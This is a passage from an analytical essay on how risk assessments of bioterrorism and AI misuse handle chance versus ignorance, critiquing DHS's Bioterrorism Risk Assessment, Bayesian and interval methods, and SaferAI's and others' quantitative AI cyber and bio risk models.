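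Secrecy would prevent both problems, and the BTRA is classified, but attackers can often see the defences that result from an assessment. The National Research Council committee noted that anyone could quickly profile some of DHS's efforts on the web.

Another of Brown and Cox's examples holds even if the attackers never learn of the assessment. The attackers can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce that death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. If the attackers know only the two probabilities, they choose B, and the defender should concentrate on B.

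But suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they use it. Otherwise they try A. The defender should now split the budget, which saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B. The table gives the average number of deaths, including some cases that Brown and Cox did not work out:

| What the attackers can find out in advance | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
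|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (they use A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attackers choose A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3 in the three rows. A defender who does not know what research the attackers can do cannot tell which is right. Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the lowest average loss in the worst case. Here that means defending against both plans, which keeps average deaths at or below 144,000.

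They also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attackers can research both plans, because the attackers will give up if neither would work. This is true of the number of attempts but not of the probability of a successful attack, which research raises from 60% to 72% in their example, whether the attackers can study B alone or both plans.

Past data can also mislead the defender about which type of attack is more dangerous. In a further example, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the type B attacks. Elite attackers succeed 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while ordinary attackers succeed 10% of the time with B and 5% with A, so both groups do better with B. If new defences against A pushed everyone towards B, the overall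 success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. Missing data causes this problem as much as strategy does, since records of who carried out each attack would have revealed the pattern.

### The case for asking experts

In May 2008, Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a professor at the University of Southern California, defended event trees in a note that DHS had commissioned. They proposed that experts estimate the probability of each attack given the current defences, and re-estimate it whenever the defences change. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural hazards.

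Ezell and von Winterfeldt agreed that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part to assess, but thought comparing them is easier. For example, many people would judge a radiological attack more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. They also pointed out that probabilistic methods can account for attackers' reactions. Von Winterfeldt and a colleague had used decision trees and event trees together to study defences against shoulder-fired missiles. They expected these defences to deter attackers from using such missiles.

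The two also polled seven specialists. Five, including Garrick and Paté-Cornell, agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using probabilistic analysis alone, but wanted to supplement it rather than replace it. The poll is weak evidence about the BTRA itself, because the specialists commented only on the general approach and may not have known the assessment. The two sides were closer than their language suggests, since the committee's published recommendation was to explore other models "in addition to using event trees".

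The committee's draft said that the BTRA "does not consider intelligent adversaries". DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had argued at a meeting in February 2007 that this was entirely possible. The published version says instead that the BTRA "does not properly model" intelligent adversaries, which is easier to defend.

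DHS's stronger objection was that attackers do not know which choice would do the most harm. The US government had spent a decade developing models of biological attacks and still could not always predict the consequences, so terrorists were unlikely to do better. DHS argued that a model whose attackers always find the most damaging option is a tool for worst-case planning. A realistic model would need data on the "perceived consequences", meaning the harm that attackers expect, and DHS had no such data.

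The committee did not really dispute this. The National Research Council chapter calls the three-stage optimisation "very conservative" and adds that preparing for the worst attack is good management. The committee also wrote that its advice did not require predicting what terrorists would do.

However, a model can overstate the risk and still recommend the right defence. Suppose agent X would kill 500 people, and the attackers know this. Agent Y would kill 1,000, but the attackers expect it to kill only 200. The defender can fully protect people against one of the two. Without any protection, a model that assumes attackers are fully informed predicts an attack with Y and 1,000 deaths. The real attackers would choose X and kill 500, so DHS is right that the model overstates the risk.

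If the attackers can see the defences, protecting against X would push them towards Y, and 1,000 people would die. Protecting against Y, as the model recommends, would leave 500 deaths. If the attackers cannot see the defences, protecting against X would save everyone, and the model's advice is wrong. The committee assumed that attackers would see large investments, which is probably more realistic for vaccine stockpiles than for undercover work. It thought an ability to limit damage was worth hiding only if that ability would change how attackers rank their options.

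### Can analysts allow for knowledge they don't have?

In 2011, Ezell and a colleague answered Brown and Cox by pointing to the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot base a probability on knowledge that only the attackers have.

Both sides are partly right. In the two-route example, no analyst can say which route an informed attacker will take. But an analyst who suspects that the attackers are informed can still calculate that such attackers would succeed 70% of the time. Brown and Cox made a similar calculation for plan B, and their original article accepted that analysts can model what attackers may learn. It is harder to know whether experts do anything like this in their heads when asked for a branch probability.

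The evidence on expert judgement is discouraging but indirect. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) for the finding that the probabilities experts assign to the actions of other countries and political leaders are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military forecasting system with a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied by quoting an evaluation of that system, according to which a crude model that mostly extended the recent past could come close to the standard while missing the start of every new conflict. None of this evidence tests predictions of biological attacks, but such attacks are so rare that experts have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

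Ezell also complained that nobody had shown Brown and Cox's methods would work on a problem of realistic size. Brown and Cox answered that a single small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often elicited probabilities lead to bad decisions in practice, or that the alternatives would do better.

### Probabilities for what attackers know and want

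*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge. In standard game theory, each side usually knows the other's options and aims, and knows that the other side knows its own. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead assigns probabilities to what the attackers might believe and want, works out what each possible kind of attacker would do, and weights the results by the probability of each kind.

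Suppose there are two routes, and the defender thinks there is a 40% chance that the attackers know which routes are good. If they don't know, they pick one at random. A simulation would run as follows:

1. Draw the quality of each route from the defender's beliefs.
2. Draw whether the attackers know the quality of the routes.
3. Work out which route they would choose.
4. Record the probability that the attack succeeds, and start again.

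The results fall into four groups:

| What the defender does not know | Probability | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes are good | 25% | 0.9 |
| One route is good, and the attackers know which | 20% | 0.9 |
| One route is good, and the attackers do not know which | 30% | 0.5 |
| Neither route is good | 25% | 0.1 |

The overall probability of success is 58%. The probabilities in the middle column are epistemic because they describe the defender's ignorance of the routes and of the attackers' knowledge, so a two-loop simulation would put these unknowns in the outer loop. The last column is aleatory because an attack could still succeed or fail even if the defender knew which row was true. The 0.5 includes the attackers' random choice between a good route and a bad one. If the defender suspected that the attackers had a fixed habit, such as always taking the northern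 route, that habit would be another unknown for the outer loop.

The defender does not need to assign a probability to an informed attacker's choice of route, because the choice follows from what the attacker knows and wants. The probability of each choice is therefore an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted. The defender can also model attackers who hold false beliefs, which addresses DHS's point about perceived consequences.

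Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also shows how useful intelligence about the attackers would be. If the defender learned that the attackers were informed, the estimate would rise from 58% to 70%, and closing a route would cut it by 20 percentage points. If the defender learned that they were uninformed, the estimate would fall to 50%, and closing a route would not lower it.

The method still depends on expert judgement, because someone has to supply the 40%, and DHS's complaint about missing data applies to that number too. Bier and Cox (2017), in *Coping with Uncertainty in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, note that experts may disagree about how much terrorists care about deaths compared with economic damage, and that the answer may differ between groups and change over time. They also describe "deep uncertainty" about whether terrorists look for the best option or settle for one that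 is good enough. This makes no difference in the routes example, because an attacker who takes the first good route does as well as one who checks them all. But a group that would be satisfied with 100 deaths may never look for an attack that kills 10,000. Attackers may also reason about what the defender believes about them, and the analyst has to decide how many steps of this reasoning to model.

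A rough probability is sometimes enough for the defender to choose well. In Brown and Cox's example with plans A and B, suppose the attackers either can find out whether B will work or can find out nothing. The defender should split the budget if the probability that they can find out about B is above 62.5%, and concentrate on B if it is lower. The experts need only judge whether the probability is above or below 62.5%, though they may be unable to do even that with so few past attacks to go by.

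## Should ignorance be expressed as a probability at all?

Analysts sometimes know so little about a probability that they cannot say whether it is above or below 50 percent. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, would still describe it with a probability distribution. Others would report only the range in which it must lie.

Suppose an attack needs three steps. Each has some probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, but the analyst knows nothing about these probabilities. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is their product.

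A Bayesian might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each step (a uniform distribution) and assume that learning about one step would reveal nothing about the others. The probability that the product is below x is then

x × [1 + ln(1/x) + ½ (ln(1/x))²]

For x = 0.5 this is about 0.97, so the Bayesian is 97% sure that the attack has less than an even chance of success. Interval arithmetic instead carries the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation. The lowest product is 0 × 0 × 0 and the highest is 1 × 1 × 1, so the attack's chance of success is somewhere between 0 and 1.

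The 97% depends on which things the analyst chooses to be ignorant about:

| Assumption | Probability that the product is below 0.5 | Average of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is uniform, independently of the others | 97% | 0.125 |
| All three steps share one unknown probability, which is uniform | 79% | 0.25 |
| The product itself is uniform | 50% | 0.5 |
| No distribution | Anything from 0 to 100% | Anything from 0 to 1 |

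A Bayesian would reject the third row, because the analyst does know that three things have to go right and that the probability of all three can't be higher than the lowest of their individual probabilities. That knowledge justifies betting against the attack, but it doesn't justify being 97% sure instead of 79%.

The interval from 0 to 1 represents the analyst's knowledge more faithfully than a distribution does, because it adds no assumptions. But it gives no guidance to anyone who has to act, since it includes both certain success and certain failure of an attack. The distribution is more useful because it gives an average, as long as readers know that the average comes from a convention and not from evidence about attackers.

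### The objection to uniform distributions

The convention of treating values as equally probable when their probabilities are unknown goes back to Laplace and is traditionally called the "principle of insufficient reason". Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya object in *Whereof one cannot speak* that not knowing how probable the values are is different from knowing that they are equally probable. If an analyst knows only a minimum and a maximum, any distribution between them could be the right one.

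Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant should believe an outcome exactly as strongly as any more specific version of it, such as "the group will use a bacterium" and "the group will use anthrax". A probability distribution gives the first statement a higher probability unless it assigns zero probability to every other bacterium. However, few analysts are this ignorant. Anyone who knows of other bacteria the group might use has a reason to think the first statement more likely.

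Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked a mailing list of risk analysts for the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually with uniform distributions, which makes a product near the middle of that range much more likely than one near the ends, though nothing in the problem justifies this. Ferson accepts that a uniform distribution may reasonably represent a single unknown number. The danger is that risk analysts read the result as a frequency, when extreme values might occur far more often than the calculated frequency.

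The problem gets worse as a model gains inputs. Ferson (2014), in *Uncertainty*, a talk to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, showed that combining many uniform inputs gives a narrow result and asked where the certainty came from. If the attack had ten unknown steps instead of three, the Bayesian would be 98% sure that its chance of success was below 1%. An analyst could therefore make an attack look almost impossible just by describing it in more steps.

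Satellite operators have a similar problem. Suppose debris will hit a satellite if it passes within 10 metres. If tracking shows only that the debris will cross somewhere on a 100-metre line centred on the satellite, a uniform distribution gives a 20% chance of collision. If the tracking is so poor that the line is 10 kilometres long, the chance falls to 0.2%, so worse data make the satellite look safer. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) attributes this result to the collision probability being epistemic. It also proves that for any probability distribution over an unknown, there are false statements that are very likely to receive a high degree of belief. In this example, if the debris is on course to hit, operators with the poor tracking will still be 99.8% sure that it will miss.

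A Bayesian could reply that 0.2% is the right betting rate if debris is equally likely to cross anywhere on the line, because most of those passes are harmless. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the false statements will matter to a decision. But a low probability can mean either that the satellite is safe or that nobody knows where the debris is, and an operator would want to know which.

### Probability boxes

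In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) proposed using probability for chance and intervals for ignorance, and carrying both through the same calculation. They objected that two-loop simulation often requires unjustified assumptions. The analyst must choose a distribution for each unknown parameter before the outer loop can run.

The usual tool for this is the probability box, or p-box. A distribution function gives the probability that harm is at or below each level. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines a p-box as a pair of such functions, one upper and one lower, with the unknown true function somewhere between them. The box is an ordinary probability distribution if the two functions coincide, and an interval if the analyst knows only a minimum and a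 maximum.

Suppose the analyst of the invented weapon from the first section knows only that θ, the probability that the weapon works, is between 0.1 and 0.5, and not which values in that range are more likely. The chance of the bad wind is still 0.2. In a second version, the analyst is also unsure how potent the agent is and knows only that all death tolls should be multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

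| | θ unknown | θ and potency unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any deaths | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Probability of more than 100 deaths | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.50 |
| Probability of more than 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Average deaths | 28 to 140 | 14 to 210 |

Chance makes the probabilities fall from row to row, and ignorance makes each entry a range. The probability of more than 100 deaths can now reach 0.50 because a slightly more potent agent kills more than 100 people even in the good wind.

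Bounds can be informative even when the analyst knows very little. Suppose all that is known about an attack is that it kills between 0 and 1,000 people and 84 on average. The probability of 1,000 deaths can then be at most 8.4%, because anything higher would push the average above 84 even if nobody died the rest of the time. (If θ is 0.3, the true figure is 6%.)

P-boxes can also allow for unknown links between quantities. In another of Ferson's examples, the analyst knows exactly how each of two quantities varies and wants the probability that their product exceeds 14. The probability is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but it could be anything from zero to 25% if nobody knows how they are related. Many analysts assume independence in such cases without saying so.

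A p-box loses some information, however. Ferson and colleagues warn that some curves inside the box may be impossible. For the weapon, a curve with a 0.50 probability of any deaths and a 0.02 probability of more than 100 would fit inside the box, but it would require the bad wind to have a probability of 0.04, and the analyst knows that this probability is 0.2.

The arithmetic can also make bounds needlessly wide when the same unknown appears twice. In the earlier example of a larger group that is more skilled but easier to detect, the probability of success was p at one step and 1 − p at another. Treating these as two separate intervals gives a product between 0 and 1, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25.

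### The Bayesian answer

The committee's 2008 review includes *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a defence of probability by Nozer Singpurwalla, a statistician at George Washington University. He separates chance from probability much as Kaplan and Garrick separated frequency from probability. Chance is objective and fixed, though nobody can observe it directly. Probability is personal, can change from day to day, and describes how someone would bet, including on the value of an unknown chance.

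On this view, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty follow the same mathematical rules, so an analyst can combine them. Singpurwalla cites the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Dennis Lindley for the claim that probability is the only satisfactory way to quantify uncertainty. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) call it the only logical way. They attribute imprecision to the experts' statements, which they say better questioning can improve.

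If probabilities are betting rates, someone who gives an attack a 30% chance of success should be willing either to buy or to sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it succeeds. The theory of imprecise probability allows an interval instead of a single number. The lower bound is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper bound is the least they would sell it for. An analyst whose interval runs from 0 to 1 would pay nothing and would not sell for less than a dollar, which amounts to refusing to bet. An official can't refuse, because leaving a city undefended is already a bet that the attack will fail or never come.

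Singpurwalla's main practical objection is that risk, in the modern technical sense, is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, and possibility theory, which grades outcomes by how possible they are, has no rule for calculating that sum. Upper and lower probabilities might allow the calculation, but Singpurwalla wrote that this "remains to be explored".

Three years later there were several rules for choosing between options, but no agreement on which to use. Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), who favour representing ignorance with intervals, describe three schools in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*. One compares the ranges directly and often cannot rank the options. Another picks a value from each range, such as the worst. The third picks one probability distribution from all those that fit the evidence and then proceeds as a Bayesian would.

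These schools can disagree about an easy case. In an earlier example, an official could protect people from only one of two weapons. The first would kill an average of between 28 and 140 people, and the second would kill 70. Comparing the ranges directly gives no answer. An official who looks at the worst case should protect against the first weapon, because it could kill 140, while one who looks at the best case should protect against the second, because the first might kill only 28. An official who assumes a uniform distribution for θ should also protect against the first weapon, because it would then kill an average of 84.

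Dubois and Guyonnet suggest a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic bounds, with weights that reflect the decision maker's attitude to ignorance. Here the official should protect against the first weapon if the pessimistic bound is weighted above 0.375. The judgement about ignorance then comes at the end of the analysis, when nobody can gather more evidence, whereas a Bayesian makes it at the start by choosing distributions for the inputs.

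The timing matters a great deal. Suppose the three-step attack would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Assigning a uniform distribution to each step's probability of success gives an average of 125 deaths. Keeping the interval until the end and weighting its two bounds equally gives 500. Both methods are meant to express complete ignorance even-handedly, yet the second estimate is four times the first.

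### What intervals offer a decision maker

In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) reject the view that "probability is perfect", but they are almost as critical of the alternatives. They accept the Bayesian approach when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision. Usually, as with the BTRA, an analyst assesses the risk and an official makes the decision, and the official has no particular reason to adopt the analyst's beliefs. Two analysts can also report the same probability even though one has abundant data and the other is mostly guessing.

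Intervals can help when experts disagree about an input but agree on its limits, because they can then accept the same bounds on the result. But an expert who finds it arbitrary to say 0.3 may find it just as arbitrary to say "between 0.2 and 0.5", and now has to defend two numbers. The range is also hard to explain. It means that the expert believes the event will happen at least as strongly as they would believe they'll draw a particular ball from an urn of five, and no more strongly than if the urn held two. Flage and colleagues report that assessors need a lot of training to think this way.

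They also found little guidance on when to abandon probability. One common suggestion, to use it only when there is enough data, is hard to apply because with enough data the true frequency is known and there is no uncertainty about it. It isn't clear how much data would justify a distribution without making it unnecessary.

They advise keeping exact probabilities in most cases and reporting the strength of the knowledge behind them. They call this knowledge weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomena well. Any one of these is enough, so the knowledge behind most of the BTRA's probabilities for attackers' choices would count as weak. Analysts should also check how much the result changes if an assumption is wrong. For a gas leak at a chemical plant, they might compare the expected deaths if the gas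 ignites at once with those if it ignites after 30 seconds. An interval is a useful addition when the evidence comes in that form, for example when an expert will give only an upper limit.

Many analysts already do something close to this. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* finds that probabilistic methods still predominate, and it leaves p-boxes out of its main classification because they only partly fit the methods in common operational use. This is stronger evidence of what analysts find convenient than of which side is right.

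### What each side has to concede

Bayesians have to concede that a distribution chosen for lack of anything better is not evidence. Singpurwalla partly concedes this, noting that people object to subjective probabilities particularly in public policy, where some objectivity is essential. The appendix recommends testing how much the results depend on the starting distributions and using conventional statistics as a check wherever hard data exist. An analyst who tries many starting distributions and reports the range of results is already close to giving an interval.

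The bounds of an interval are judgements too, as Dubois (2010) acknowledges in *Representation, Propagation, and Decision Issues in Risk Analysis Under Incomplete Probabilistic Information*, which recommends using bounds and subjective probabilities together. Someone decided that θ could not be below 0.1 or above 0.5, and a wrong limit can mislead as badly as a wrong distribution. If the bounds don't settle a decision, someone also has to add a preference or a probability.

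Bounds on the expected number of deaths are sometimes enough to decide whether to buy a defence. The first weapon kills between 28 and 140 people on average, depending on θ. Whatever θ is, a defence that would prevent all of these deaths is worth buying at the price officials would pay to save 20 lives, and not worth buying at the price they would pay to save 150. Officials need to know which values of θ are more likely only if the price is between what they would pay to save 28 lives and what they would pay to save 140.

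The bounds for the three-step attack are too wide to settle anything. Ferson advises people who find their bounds too wide to add the missing information. For example, if a laboratory showed that one step could succeed at most a fifth of the time, the whole attack could also succeed at most a fifth of the time, however little anyone knew about the other two steps.

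## How do current models of AI misuse treat the two kinds of uncertainty?

Researchers who model AI misuse have mostly represented their ignorance with probability distributions or left it out. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, considered the alternatives but chose distributions. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that imprecise probabilities cleanly separate ignorance from chance, but warn that they can be hard to compute with.

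When interpreting any such model, it helps to ask what the program samples, what the spread on the chart measures, and whether the results include chance variation in how attacks turn out. The BTRA's reviewers interpreted the spread on its main chart in several different ways. SaferAI's documents are much easier to interpret, but the answer is nearly the same.

### SaferAI's cyber models

In December 2025 SaferAI published models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario they multiply four factors:

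average annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 hacking tactics, to break each attack into steps. They estimated the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, then multiplied these probabilities to get the attack's overall probability of success.

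They did this for three levels of AI: no AI, the best AI available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The "uplift" is the increase from the level without AI.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. The organisers asked what value each factor would take if a given test task were the hardest that an AI could solve. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert faced 50 questions in each round. Every answer included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them.

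This took too much work to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The program combines the answers as follows:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from distributions that match that expert's answers.
3. Multiply the values to get an average annual loss, and store it.
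4. Return to step 1.

The stored losses form a mixture of the experts' beliefs. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time is a good choice. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 0.1 while another gives each 0.5. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average probability of success of 0.13. Picking an expert separately for each step would give 0.09, because it would ignore that the same person is pessimistic about both. The BTRA's program could not represent such a link.

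The models still lack some links between factors. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues note that more attackers would probably try an attack that was more likely to succeed, but the models do not connect the number of attackers to the chance of success. The 2008 committee made a similar complaint about the BTRA, where the attackers' choices did not respond to the rest of the model.

### What the spread on SaferAI's charts measures

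SaferAI's program never simulates an attack. According to the method paper, "All randomness reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters, not run-to-run outcome variability." The simulated experts are likewise told to estimate the mean success rate across many varied attempts, and to give an interval that reflects confidence in that estimate rather than variation within a population.

Each stored loss is therefore a conditional mean, E(Y | θ), where Y is the actual loss in a year and θ stands for the values of all the factors. The cyber report's main uncertainty figure plots the distribution of these means for each scenario and level of AI. In the caption, Murray and colleagues correctly describe the figure as showing epistemic uncertainty in mean annual risk. Readers can thus learn from the caption what the figure measures, whereas Washburn had to work out what the BTRA's chart measured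 from its documents.

But the figure has the gap that Washburn complained about, since it leaves out how much actual losses vary from year to year.

| | BTRA main chart (2006) | SaferAI cyber models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the program samples | Branch probabilities | All four factors, from one expert at a time |
| What the spread measures | Doubt about average harm | Doubt about average harm |
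| Does it include doubt about the damage from an attack? | Apparently not, for most agents | Yes |
| Units | Share of the total risk | Dollars, or multiples of the risk without AI |
| Does the assessment show chance elsewhere? | Yes, in a family of risk curves | Not in the main results |

SaferAI's charts are better than the BTRA's in several respects, but the BTRA's risk curves at least showed how bad an attack might be.

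Leaving out chance matters more for some types of attack than for others. Suppose analysts model two types and are equally unsure how often each succeeds. The common type succeeds an average of either 5,000 or 15,000 times a year, and each success costs $100,000. The rare type succeeds an average of either 0.05 or 0.15 times a year, and each success costs $10 billion. Successes occur independently.

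| | Common, small attacks | Rare, huge attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Possible average annual losses | $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion |
| Probability of a year with no loss | Practically zero | 91% |
| Probability of losing more than $2 billion in a year | Practically zero | 9% |

SaferAI's method would produce the same graph for the common and the rare attacks, with one spike at $0.5 billion and another at $1.5 billion. This is a good forecast of next year's loss from the common attacks, because good and bad luck cancel out over thousands of attacks, but the loss from the rare attacks would not be close to either amount in any year.

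Phishing is probably closer to the left-hand column, and sabotage of a large power station is probably closer to the right. Even common attacks may not be independent, since one flaw in popular software can expose thousands of firms at once. According to the cyber report, ransom payments and other costs can also fluctuate wildly from year to year.

The method paper's summary is less careful than its description of the sampling. The summary says the method can produce claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". The program cannot support such a claim, because it never simulates the actual damages in a given year. It can support a claim in the paper's introduction, that one is 90% confident that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The difference can be large. For the rare attacks, an analyst would be certain that the expected annual loss is above $0.4 billion,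 yet the probability that next year's actual loss exceeds that amount is only 9%.

The cyber report also uses "tail risk" in two senses. The curves in its main figure get flatter as AI improves, which the researchers describe as an increase in tail risk. The tail of such a curve represents the possibility that the average is much higher than the experts think, not the possibility of a disastrous year. In their discussion of limitations, the researchers use the term for rare, catastrophic attacks, which they say their method handles poorly. They suggest modelling these attacks separately and add that decision makers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a given level.

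The method paper says that leaving out the full range of outcomes probably makes the estimate of total risk too low. But averaging over chance does not lower an average, so the estimate is too low only if the experts forgot about rare disasters when they estimated the average damage. They may well have, because an average is hard to judge by intuition when a few extreme cases dominate it.

For some purposes, an analyst wants the conditional mean. Using the same samples, the researchers found that the four factors contribute about equally to their uncertainty about the average loss. This calculation can help them decide what to study next, and adding chance would only make the result less clear. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

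### Whose ignorance the charts show

In the BTRA, much of the spread came from a formula. In eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the spread for the estimates with AI came from a language model.

Both the human and the simulated experts worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

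The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the human experts did. The human experts became less sure as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a system, but the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. Five roles played by one language model may share most of its opinions, so the curves for the other eight scenarios are probably too narrow, even as measures of epistemic uncertainty alone.

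The human experts' ranges were not entirely reliable either. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked a factor's value without AI and gave a value with AI that was a third as large.

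An expert's spread can also change the estimated average. For quantities, SaferAI's program fits a curve whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × likeliest value + highest value) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 attempts a year. The mean is 23.5 if the expert's probability distribution runs from 1 to 100, but only 10 if it runs from 5 to 15. An expert who becomes more confident while keeping the same best guess can therefore cut the estimated risk by more than half.

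Something like this seems to have happened in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, where the modelled risk was lower with the best AI of 2025 than without AI. The researchers attribute the reductions to the language model's argument that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and to its often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. The second reason has nothing to do with attackers, so it would be unwise to read much into either reduction.

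The bar charts of uplift also need careful reading. Each bar shows the average risk with AI divided by the average risk without it. The error bars cover the middle half of the sampled risks with AI, each divided by that same average risk without AI. Suppose the loss without AI is equally likely to be $10 million or $30 million, and AI exactly doubles it. The uplift is certain to be 2, but the error bar would run from 1 to 3. DHS made a similar choice when it divided every agent's risk by the mean total instead of by the total in each sampled tree.

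The error bar, which covers the middle half of the samples, does not always include the average. In the human experts' results, the average, shown by the top of the bar, is above the entire error bar because a minority of samples with very large losses pull it up. A reader who took the error bar for the plausible range would miss these samples, which matter most.

### Estimates for biological attacks

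Biological attacks are closest to the BTRA's subject, and there are far fewer data on them than on cyberattacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a simple model based on past cases, expert estimates and rates of comparable events. Its conclusion is conditional. According to SaferAI's method paper, the report estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI increased the share of science graduates with a certain skill by ten percentage points.

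With an estimate in this form, a reader who doubts that AI gives people the skill can reject the "if" and still use the rest. The estimate also gives the probability of an event, so it does not average together years with an epidemic and years without one. But, as with the two worlds in the second section, a probability of 1% a year could mean either that the attack is well understood and rare, or that there is a 1% chance that it is easy and will happen every year.

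Kim and Potluri's *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) takes almost the reverse approach to SaferAI. It treats each step in a set of AI-written instructions as a trial that succeeds or fails by chance, and estimates each step's probability of success from an AI's results on similarly worded test questions. It then multiplies these probabilities together and weights the result by the average number of casualties in past attacks to get a single number, the expected casualties per attempt.

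So the method samples chance outcomes but reports only their average. A score of 10 could mean ten casualties every time, or 1,000 casualties in one attempt out of a hundred. The score also leaves out uncertainty about the step probabilities themselves, which seems to be large. When two human specialists rated the instructions, their estimate of the probability of success was 14 times the method's in one case and about 40% lower in another. This comparison looks more like evidence that nobody knows these probabilities very well than like the indirect support for the method that Kim and Potluri see in it.

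They also write that a 10% deviation in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. Their derivation shows only that an analyst can replace slightly different step probabilities with their average. It does not cover errors in the average itself. If ten step probabilities were all 10% too high, the product would be 2.6 times too high.

To get an annual figure, they multiply the score by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017. This treats every mass murder as an attempt at this kind of attack, and the annual figure has no range to reflect how doubtful that assumption is. They do tell readers to treat the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates.

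### Expected harm as a safety threshold

AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and some researchers want to express these as expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), following SaferAI's approach. They estimated that public access to an AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released that April, would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's expected losses.

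Anterola and colleagues calculated this figure without sampling. SaferAI's method calls for carrying ranges through the calculation, but they postponed that step and call their numbers "point calibrations, not propagated distributions". They do discuss how much the figure could change. It is proportional to an estimate of current cybercrime losses, $500 billion a year, whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone would put the added loss between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Better defences against the most common attacks could also reduce the added loss.

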